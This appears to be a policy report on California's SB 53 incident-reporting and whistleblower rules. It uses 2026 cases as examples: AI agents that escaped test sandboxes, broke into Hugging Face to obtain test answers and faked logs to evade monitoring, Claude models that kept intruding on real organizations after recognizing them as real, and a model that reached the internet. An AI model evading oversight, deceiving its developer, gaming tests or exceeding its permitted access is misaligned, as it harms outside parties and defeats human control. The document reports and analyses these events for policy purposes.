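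Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI credits the discovery to an internal security alert on 19 July, but the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as claiming that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The date could matter because SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident. The outside investigators examined only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded, so they can't resolve who knew what.

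### What happened in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

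The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognized that the target was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where 15 real systems ran it. It then used credentials taken from a security company to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

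The earliest runs took place in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until late July. The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were still in a simulation.

### Were these critical safety incidents?

None of these accounts mentions a death or injury, which rules out two of the four kinds of critical safety incident and makes a third very unlikely.

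| Kind of incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights, with death or injury | No | No |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | Arguably loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

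OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three model behaviours on the statutory list. But they did not cause harm on the statutory scale. If they had disrupted a hospital's equipment and injured one patient, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control.

Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that doesn't require harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omits deception when it describes the reporting duty as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. Faking activity logs probably counts as deception if the purpose was to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, but breaking through a technical barrier doesn't necessarily count.

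KQED also concluded that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that seems too hasty. The exclusion applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit" the deceptive behaviour itself. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it described a test that prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation", meaning hacking. A company could argue that asking a model for sophisticated hacking also encourages it to hide what it did. But OpenAI wanted the agents to attack a practice target, not to mislead OpenAI, and as KQED itself puts it, "They were not told to leave the building". The first messages between agents also appeared during training, which isn't an evaluation.

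KQED describes an example that fits the exclusion much better. A researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. The researcher was trying to elicit an escape, but the exclusion might not cover what happened next, when Mythos found a way to the wider internet.

It is harder to say whether the Hugging Face attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the statute sets no baseline for measuring an increase. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed, which supports the view that the risk had risen. Against that view, the agents were trying to get test answers, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency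 to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. This finding is a weak defence, because the agents ran without those protections and SB 53 covers internal use.

Anthropic has the easier case. Its models misled outsiders, but Anthropic reports no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment, and the models didn't have to deceive Anthropic to get online because the internet connection was already open. If the models didn't deceive their developer, the exclusion for tests doesn't matter.

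### What the state decided

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs when he spoke, unless OpenAI had already told the state privately. The office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident didn't meet the test for deception.

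Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have too, because it covered deception outside a test without requiring proof that the deception increased catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to broaden developers' duties by requiring them to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

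### What an OpenAI employee could have reported

Suppose a member of OpenAI's safety staff had connected the May observations with the outage in the week before the attack, and wanted to warn the Attorney General. The facts would have fitted the list of model behaviours unusually well, but the size of the harm would have been the difficulty.

A report that accurately predicted what happened would have had the weakest claim to legal protection. A warning that "these agents may break into another company to cheat on a test" describes a serious problem, but not harm on the statutory scale or a danger to public health or safety. To be protected for reporting such a danger, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear something worse than what happened, such as an attack that shut down a hospital or a power grid.

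That fear might have been reasonable. By early July, agents had repeatedly got around their restrictions, shared what they learned and gained administrator access to an internal system. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state's later lawsuit mentions a similar fear about power grids and hospitals. But the state sued after the attack, and a court would judge the employee on what was known before it. OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed out that nothing outside the company had yet suffered serious damage.

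The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois set no casualty threshold, but they would still have required a specific danger to the public. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether the law would protect such a warning.

Reporting a violation might have worked better. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. OpenAI later acknowledged that it didn't run these tests under the monitoring it used for much of its other internal work, and that the current version of that monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. If OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its framework, any employee who knew it was missing could have reported its absence as a violation.

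The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. An employee who knew about both the assurances and the evidence could also have reported this in July under section 1102.5. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, but the employee would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that it had. An employee who sent internal documents to support the report would still have had to consider section 1102.5's trade-secret exception.

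The most useful report might have been an internal one, from the OpenAI team that saw the warning signs in May to the leaders who handled the July outage. The company admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. But SB 53 would have protected a warning about the danger, even one made to a superior, only if it met the catastrophic-risk test.

### What an Anthropic employee could have reported

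A week before the first Anthropic incident in April, probably nobody had enough information to report anything, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environment was connected to the internet. Someone who had noticed the connection would have seen a configuration error, and would have struggled to present it as a risk to more than 50 people. That person might also have worked for Irregular, and California's reporting routes don't cover outside contractors.

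By mid-July, Anthropic's records contained the evidence, and an employee who read the relevant transcript could have reported access that had already happened. That access might have violated computer-crime law, although Anthropic would answer that such offences generally require intent and that nobody at the company had intended the access. An employee who reasonably misunderstood the intent requirement might still be protected, as Contreras was when he misread the Equal Pay Act.

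Employees would have found it harder to report developers' silence about the incidents as a violation. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US law requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. Those laws might cover Anthropic's most serious incident if the database rows contained such information, but the duty to notify might fall on the organization whose data it was.

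### The incidents under the EU's test

The EU's threshold for a serious incident starts at one death or serious harm to one person's health, but neither company's incidents clearly meet it. The best argument that they do would be that the agents' access to private data breached EU rules protecting fundamental rights. That argument would be stronger for another event, listed in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which an AI agent gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. If the records had belonged to patients in the EU, the company would have struggled to call the matter purely technical.

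An employee in the EU who warned about OpenAI's agents before the attack could have reported inadequate cybersecurity or a failure to mitigate systemic risk, without predicting any deaths. However, the model that led the attack was for research only and may have fallen outside the AI Act, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The attack also came about three weeks before 2 August 2026, when the Commission says whistleblower protection for reports about the Act begins.

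### What is publicly known about reports and enforcement

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include that office. Anthropic's list of those it notified or tried to reach includes Irregular, the affected organizations and the operators of a software registry, but no state agency. Either company could have filed confidentially, even if it believed that SB 53 didn't require a report.

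Outsiders can't settle the question with a records request. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's public records law doesn't cover companies' incident reports, their assessments of risk from internal use, or covered employees' reports. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may see incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first summary until 2027. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

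Employees' reports are just as hard to count. A covered employee may have warned the Attorney General about either company's tests without the public learning of it. A retaliation lawsuit would normally leave a public court file, but a dispute that ends in private arbitration or an early settlement might not.

In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model in breach of its own safety commitments, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. This was probably the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53, and it concerned the company's promises, not an incident. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the framework's relevant wording was ambiguous. State officials wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, Nolan reports. An employee who had read the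 framework the same way as the watchdog would have had a decent argument for reasonable cause, since outsiders had reached the same conclusion.

The state has gone further over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring it to change its practices. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

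The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because it can base an unfair-competition claim on a breach of another statute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Under SB 53, that would be a violation only if the policies were part of the company's published framework, or if OpenAI had made materially false statements about them.

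According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows of. Without those details, neither the state nor the public can tell whether any of the incidents was a critical safety incident that OpenAI should have reported, though an employee who worked on one of the tests might be able to.

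## Do narrow or vague definitions change what people report?

Narrow or vague definitions probably change what people report, but no published study appears to isolate the effect of an AI-risk threshold on reporting. To do that, researchers would have to compare people who saw the same danger under different legal definitions. Existing studies cover related questions, such as why whistleblowers hesitate and how people respond when the rules demand more proof. They bear on three possible effects: people who aren't sure they qualify may stay silent, officials may receive fewer weak reports, and employees may reword or delay a warning until it fits the definition.

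### Staying silent

Even people who follow SB 53 closely disagree about what it covers. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a danger would cause. The newspaper's comparison table lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs, but Wiener told the paper he thought protection applied "before or after". Wiener is right about covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, and they need only reasonable cause, not proof. But an engineer who relied on the newspaper might well decide not to report a danger.

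A definition without a casualty figure can also leave people unsure. A federal law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree so widely about AI.

The evidence is better on why whistleblowers in general hesitate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in more than 40 percent of them, and between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. At least 90 percent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, so few were in the position of an engineer who has seen one strange log and can't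 tell how serious the problem is.

The sample also includes only people who spoke up and got results, and most of them are well known. Famous cases may be unusually harsh, since earlier research cited in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found retaliation rates of only 6 to 38 percent.

Whether employees report misconduct may depend more on how serious it seems than on the law. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2018) describes survey experiments in which Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked about 2,000 employees what they and others would do if their company were defrauding the government on a construction contract, at some risk to the public. A duty to report could be enough to make people report acts they found morally offensive, but money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor. If AI employees think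 the same way, SB 53 protects warnings about the dangers they would be most willing to report anyway and leaves out smaller ones, where they need more encouragement. But the experiments compared legal incentives, not definitions, and people may overestimate how willing they would be to report.

### What AI company staff say

AIWI and Coventry University have set up an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report but doesn't appear to have released any results yet. Because respondents choose to take part, they may be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI can't fully verify where respondents work, although it asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

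Surveying these employees can be difficult. AIWI said one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign among the company's staff, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

The most direct evidence so far comes from interviews. In *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, AIWI reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One insider said they were "not well-informed" about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal. AIWI, which campaigns for better policies, chose which quotations to publish. The interviews also provide little evidence about definitions, since an employee who doesn't know where to send a report may never consider whether 50 people are at risk.

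Surveys of other workers suggest the same. In a law firm's survey of more than 1,000 Americans, one in three said they would refuse to report misconduct for fear of retaliation (Corporate Compliance Insights, *News Roundup May 14 2026*, 2026). In a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI, three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting harmful AI behavior internally, while 90 percent of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns (HRreview, *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*). Neither survey shows how employees of a frontier developer would answer.

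Some insiders avoid the legally protected routes. AIWI has collected six named and 16 anonymous cases of people speaking out at AI and big technology companies. It says that anonymous disclosure through journalists, which California's whistleblower laws don't protect, is now far more common than public disclosure. This could mean that insiders distrust the protected routes, but AIWI can count only cases that become public, so its collection wouldn't include a confidential report to the Attorney General.

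### Fewer weak reports

The best evidence that stricter rules reduce weak reports comes from Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment with 600 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. They played in groups of four, as an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. In each round, the employer could make money by harming the third party. The employee saw whether this had happened and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. The employer could then fire the employee, unless the rules of that version of the game prevented it.

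Employers earned more by replacing less productive employees, so those employees had a reason to make a false report if it would save their jobs. The table shows the results under three sets of rules. The last two rows give the share of real misconduct that employees reported, multiplied by the share of reports that prosecutors investigated.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if an investigation confirms misconduct |
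|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| More productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Real misconduct reported and investigated, less productive employees | 71% | 63% | 73% |
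| Real misconduct reported and investigated, more productive employees | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Protecting every report brought in more true reports but also many more false ones, and prosecutors responded by investigating fewer. As a result, real misconduct was slightly less likely to lead to both a report and an investigation than with no protection. Employers didn't behave any better. When protection required proof, false reports fell sharply and true ones stayed common.

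Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend requiring proof, because real whistleblowers could wait years for a court to confirm what they said. One version of their game protected every report and was meant to represent laws with a reasonable-belief standard, but every report in it met that standard automatically. Outside the game, an employer can argue in court that an employee had no good grounds for a report, and an official can read the evidence. The prosecutor in the game saw only that someone had made a report.

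Another version of the experiment came closer to the uncertainty an AI employee faces. Investigations missed 30 percent of real misconduct, so an employee who told the truth could still end up unprotected. The reporting rate for real misconduct fell from 92 to 86 percent among less productive employees and from 80 to 76 percent among more productive ones, but neither drop was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that uncertainty silences people, because the players knew the misconduct had happened and earned only about 21 euros each on average. An engineer at an AI company may be unsure about the danger itself and could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

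The experiment varied how much proof the rules required, not which dangers they covered. A casualty threshold filters reports by the size of the danger, and even a small danger can be well documented. SB 53 could exclude a report, backed by test results, that a model might kill 40 people, while allowing a much more speculative one about a pandemic. The requirement of reasonable cause does more to filter out weak reports, and it would still do so without the 50-casualty threshold.

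### Rewording and delay

No study appears to have measured whether employees reword their warnings to fit a statute. But the Hamburg experiment shows that people adapt their reporting to the conditions for protection, since far fewer employees filed false reports when only a confirmed report could save their jobs.

An AI employee who knows the definition has a similar reason to describe a danger as larger than it seems. An engineer might change "The filter fails in Welsh" to "this failure could foreseeably lead to the deaths of more than 50 people". The second version may be more useful if the engineer had to work out how the harm would happen in order to meet the definition. If the engineer just added the number to gain protection, officials would learn less from the report, and the company's lawyers could attack the exaggeration.

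Delay may be the greater danger, because people often report in stages. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67 percent of whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, but more than 80 percent of the last ones went outside it. Early internal warnings are the most likely to fall short of a high threshold, because the employee has had the least time to gather evidence.

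The Hugging Face attack began about six weeks after OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs, so employees may have little time to report what they see. A safety employee who waited for evidence of a danger to more than 50 people would probably still have been waiting when the attack started. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI held back a warning for this reason.

### Do whistleblowers really uncover 40 percent of fraud?

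Campaigners often cite figures about corporate fraud to support whistleblower laws. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. They cite Katyal, who attributes nearly 40 percent of initial fraud detection to "employee tips" and cites a 2017 article in the San Francisco Chronicle. The figures almost certainly come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), which has the same figures for internal audits and management reviews.

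That report attributes 39.1 percent of detections to tips, including those from customers and suppliers. Employees provided 51.5 percent of the tips, so employee tips accounted for about 20 percent of detections (0.391 × 0.515). If every anonymous tip also came from an employee, the share would be about 26 percent.

Other figures are similar. In the association's 2026 study of 2,402 cases, 43 percent of detections followed a tip, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that 55 percent of tips came from employees. Together these figures imply that about 24 percent of detections followed an employee tip. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, cited by Mechtenberg and colleagues, found that employees uncovered 17 percent of 216 reported frauds at large US corporations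 between 1996 and 2004, more than auditors, the media or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The 2016 report covers 2,410 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2014 and October 2015, according to EisnerAmper's *Tips Still Top the List of Fraud Detection Methods* (2016). It leaves out undiscovered fraud, so the figure can't be a share of all fraud. The cases also concern "occupational fraud", which Insurance Journal's *Report to the Nations 2018 Global Study on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2018) defines as fraud against an organization by its own officers, directors or employees. A company usually wants to know who is stealing from it, but it may be much less pleased to hear that its main product is dangerous.

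The figure also doesn't measure what legal protection achieves. Only 7.4 percent of the whistleblowers in the *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* went first to law enforcement or a regulator. Tips uncovered 47.3 percent of frauds at organizations with a hotline and 28.2 percent at those without one. Part of that gap may be due to size, because larger organizations are more likely to have hotlines and also detect more fraud through tips.

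### Aviation, nuclear power and railways

Older safety laws avoid asking employees to estimate casualties, although they do so in different ways.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nuclear employee protection | Railway employee protection | SB 53's danger clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can report | Any safety problem, including minor events | An alleged violation of nuclear safety law | "A hazardous safety or security condition" | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
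| What the protection prevents | A regulator's penalty for the reporter's own accidental violation | Retaliation by the employer | Retaliation by the employer | Retaliation by the employer |
| Number of reports | Roughly 100,000 a year | Hundreds of allegations a year to the regulator | Apparently no national count | First official summary due from 2027 |
| What filters weak reports | Analysts, after the reports arrive | Detailed safety rules and the regulator's staff | Good faith | The definition, the employee's job and reasonable cause |

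NASA runs the aviation reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has received more than two million reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. People don't have to judge whether an event is serious enough to report. NASA's analysts read the reports and look for patterns, such as many pilots misreading the same runway sign.

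Aviation's approach to reporting would be hard to copy for AI. Airlines operate millions of similar flights, so small errors repeat and analysts can compare them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an unusual test could identify the company, and perhaps the employee, even without names. AI engineers also have no license to protect, which is what gives pilots a personal reason to report their own mistakes.

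A separate aviation law, not the reporting system, protects employees from their employers, and it covers reports of violations of aviation safety rules. The table in the San Francisco Public Press, which lists aviation, motor vehicle and railway workers as equally free to report "any safety hazard", therefore overstates what aviation employees can safely report under that law.

Nuclear law's threshold is as vague as California's, but it applies to companies. Plant operators and their suppliers must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a "major reduction in the degree of protection" for public health and safety. They generally have 60 days to evaluate a possible defect, and must send an interim report if they need longer. The company, which has the data and specialists, must work out whether a problem amounts to a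 substantial safety hazard. An engineer can report an alleged violation without showing that it does.

That arrangement depends on detailed technical requirements the commission has written over decades, and on the inspectors it keeps at nuclear power plants. AI companies don't yet face rules this detailed.

The railway law, whose good-faith standard Bullock and Arnold cite, comes closest to protecting reports of danger alone, and it has no minimum number of victims. Its bar for refusing to work is much higher, generally requiring an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no reasonable alternative. A railway worker therefore needs a stronger reason to stop a train than to report a loose rail, whereas SB 53 applies its highest threshold to reporting.

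However, a loose rail is easier to check than a model's hidden abilities. An inspector can look at the track the same afternoon, while officials might need weeks and access to the model to assess a warning about deception. A good-faith rule could therefore cost more to run for AI than for railways, even if it brought in only a few hundred reports a year.

Retaliation complaints don't show how many of these safety reports were weak. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles such complaints under aviation, nuclear, railway and many other laws. It decided 27,921 cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56 percent of them, according to figures that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite. But a worker who correctly reported a hazard can still lose because they filed the complaint too late or because the employer had another reason for firing them.

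### What the 2027 data could show

Beginning on 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report annually on disclosures by covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services to report annually on critical safety incidents. Both must publish anonymized and aggregated information about what they have reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The law doesn't specify which figures to include, so the Attorney General could publish a single total without separating dangers from violations or showing how many warnings fell below the threshold. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies publish at least the number of cases, their outcomes and how long each took.

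Even detailed figures would miss most of the relevant behavior. They would omit employees who stayed silent, reports that stayed inside a company, and disclosures to journalists. They might also omit reports of violations from employees who aren't covered, such as accountants and recruiters.

A low number of reports would be particularly hard to interpret. It could mean that companies had few dangers to report, that managers dealt with them, or that employees thought they wouldn't qualify. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe a similar problem with field data. If the number of reports doesn't change after a new law, the law may have failed to encourage anyone to report, or it may have encouraged reporting so well that companies behaved better.

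The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports and investigations if the data is held centrally. Those figures span every field of EU law the Directive covers, so they may not show how many reports concerned AI.

AIWI's survey could reveal more about why people stay silent if it asks those who kept a concern to themselves whether the law affected their decision. Researchers could also test the definitions directly by describing the same hypothetical danger to AI company staff, telling half of them that the law covers any substantial and specific danger and the other half that it covers only risks to more than 50 people. Comparing how many in each group say they would report it, and to whom, would give the first direct estimate of the threshold's effect, although people might act differently in a real case.

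## Would different wording protect more of the reports that matter?

If California protected warnings about any "substantial and specific danger" to the public, an employee who feared a failure that could kill 40 people would probably be protected. But employees would be less sure which warnings were protected, because a court would have to decide what "substantial" and "specific" meant in each case. Removing SB 53's list of model behaviours while keeping its 50-person threshold would help employees who warn of large accidents, but not those who warn of smaller ones. Congress has several proposals before it but doesn't appear to have enacted any as of early December 2026.

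### One danger under seven wordings

Suppose a city uses a frontier developer's model to run the ventilation fans in a road tunnel. An engineer at the developer finds that, since an update, the model might switch the fans off during a fire, which could kill up to 40 people. Managers have read the engineer's analysis and added a warning to the user manual, but the engineer thinks the warning is useless. The company has broken no law and no promise in its safety framework. The table shows whether each wording would protect a report to an authority listed in the law. In the last column, only the number of people in the tunnel is different.

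| Wording | Up to 40 people at risk | Up to 60 people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: more than 50 people, a single incident, a listed model behaviour | No | No, because this kind of accident isn't on the list |
| S. 1792: "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" | Probably, if the engineer reasonably thinks the manual isn't enough | Same |
| "Substantial and specific danger" alone | Probably | Probably |
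| SB 53's figures, with no list of behaviours | No | Probably |
| Colorado's bill: "substantial risk to public safety or security" | Probably | Probably |
| A crossed company threshold | Only if the company has set one for this danger | Same |
| A near miss | Only if the fans have already failed without hurting anyone | Same |

### Grassley's bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, covers current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, not only frontier developers. They could report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger", whether it threatens national security or the public's health or safety. The bill sets no minimum number of victims. The risk of traffic accidents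 on one parkway was a sufficient danger in the Chambers case, so the risk of 40 deaths in a tunnel should be too, if the engineer can show that the fans might really fail.

The wording about the company's response is a weakness. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response to it, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient". In the tunnel case, the employer could point to the manual.

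This somewhat overstates the burden, because S. 1792 protects an employee who reports conduct they reasonably believe is a violation. The engineer wouldn't have to prove that the manual was inadequate. Timing may be a bigger problem. On the day the engineer discovers the fault, the company hasn't had a chance to respond, so there may not yet be a failure for the engineer to report. Read literally, the bill might not protect the engineer's first email to a manager, even though it expressly covers internal reports.

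In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. S. 1792 would do little for staff at an independent testing organization that works with a developer but isn't paid by it, because the bill restrains only an employer that pays the person. The developer could respond to a report by cutting off the tester's access. The amendment presumably has the same gap. Gitau and colleagues recommend covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

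### The same figures without the list

Ganz and Koch, in their July 2026 guide for legislators, prefer New York's approach of protecting reports of dangers to public health and safety. As a fallback, they would accept SB 53's figures if the law does not restrict how the harm might happen.

This wording would close the gap for accidents. It would also cover an attack on hospitals by a gang that used a model and approved every step, if enough patients were in danger. The tunnel engineer would still have no protection for a warning that 40 people were in danger, however strong the evidence.

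The result might change if legislators also dropped the words "single incident", which don't appear in the guide's summary of the fallback. If three tunnels used the same model and a fire in each could kill 40 people, the engineer could add the deaths together and report a risk to 120 people. Legislators would then have to decide how far apart in time the deaths or injuries could be, because over 20 years a popular product with a small defect could easily injure more than 50 people.

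### Colorado's "substantial risk"

A 2025 Colorado bill, HB25-1212, would have protected an AI developer's employees if they had reasonable cause to believe that its activities "pose a substantial risk to public safety or security". The protection, as quoted by Bullock and Arnold, applied "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law", which would have prevented an employer from arguing that a report wasn't protected because the activity was lawful.

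The Colorado wording doesn't require the risk to be specific, so it could help an employee who finds that a model has become much better at hiding its actions from monitoring but can't yet say whom it might hurt. It might also cover an employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast, a complaint that federal courts would probably treat as a disagreement over policy. The tunnel engineer doesn't need the broader wording, because the engineer has already identified a particular fault and the people it threatens.

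### Company thresholds and near misses

A law could instead protect employees who report that a model has crossed a capability threshold in the company's own framework. They could rely on a test result rather than having to forecast deaths. This would work well for weapons and hacking, which companies already test for. It probably wouldn't help the tunnel engineer, because companies set these thresholds for catastrophic risks and are unlikely to have one for ventilation.

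It could also discourage companies from setting strict thresholds. Bullock and Arnold raised a similar objection in April 2025 to a draft of the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. The draft seemed to protect reports of danger only when the conduct violated company policy, and they warned that this would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". SB 53's framework duty already creates some pressure against strict policies. Legislators could limit this effect by protecting threshold reports in addition to reports of danger, so that a company would gain nothing by having no thresholds.

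Protection for near misses would let employees report something that has happened instead of something that might. S. 1792 does this for security by covering any lapse that could allow someone to steal advanced AI technology, even if nobody has tried. The tunnel engineer could report a near miss if the fans had stopped for two minutes one night when the tunnel was empty. An engineer who found the same fault by reading the code would have to wait until the fans stopped to report it. So near-miss protection is useful alongside a danger clause, but a poor replacement for one.

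### Arguments for a narrow definition

SB 53's danger clause, unlike California's general statute, has no trade-secret exception, so a covered employee can give officials unpublished test results, and perhaps instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. Each such report creates another copy that someone could steal or leak. One argument is that legislators should therefore allow these disclosures only when the danger is enormous.

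The risk of a leak depends mainly on who receives the information and how they store it. A file about a danger to 40 people is no easier to steal than one about a danger to 4,000. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, partly because it would reassure companies about their secrets. A state could widen the definition of catastrophic risk and keep SB 53's short list of recipients. The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to S. 1792, which protects reports to any member of Congress, because 535 offices are unlikely to be equally good at protecting model secrets.

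Supporters of a narrow clause can also argue that it produces better-informed reports. The Institute for Law & AI makes this argument for limiting the clause to covered employees. Someone who has to explain how more than 50 people could be hurt may also think harder about the mechanism. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, and perhaps to limit who can report, but a weaker reason to exclude the tunnel engineer, who already understands the fault. The current clause also doesn't protect some well-informed people, such as outside evaluators.

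The best practical argument against protecting more reports may be that officials lack the expertise to assess them. The Institute thinks California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services both need access to specialists, and Ganz and Koch say the same of any agency that receives AI reports. If a state protected many more warnings before hiring anyone who could assess them, a serious one might go unread. The Hamburg experiment partly supports this, because prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports when the rules protected every report.

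The casualty threshold is poorly suited to saving officials' time, however. Officials would get the reports that are hardest to check, about pandemics and escaped models, but not a report about a faulty ventilation system that an ordinary safety inspector could test. Without the threshold, requiring reasonable cause would still discourage baseless reports, and officials could handle the most urgent ones first.

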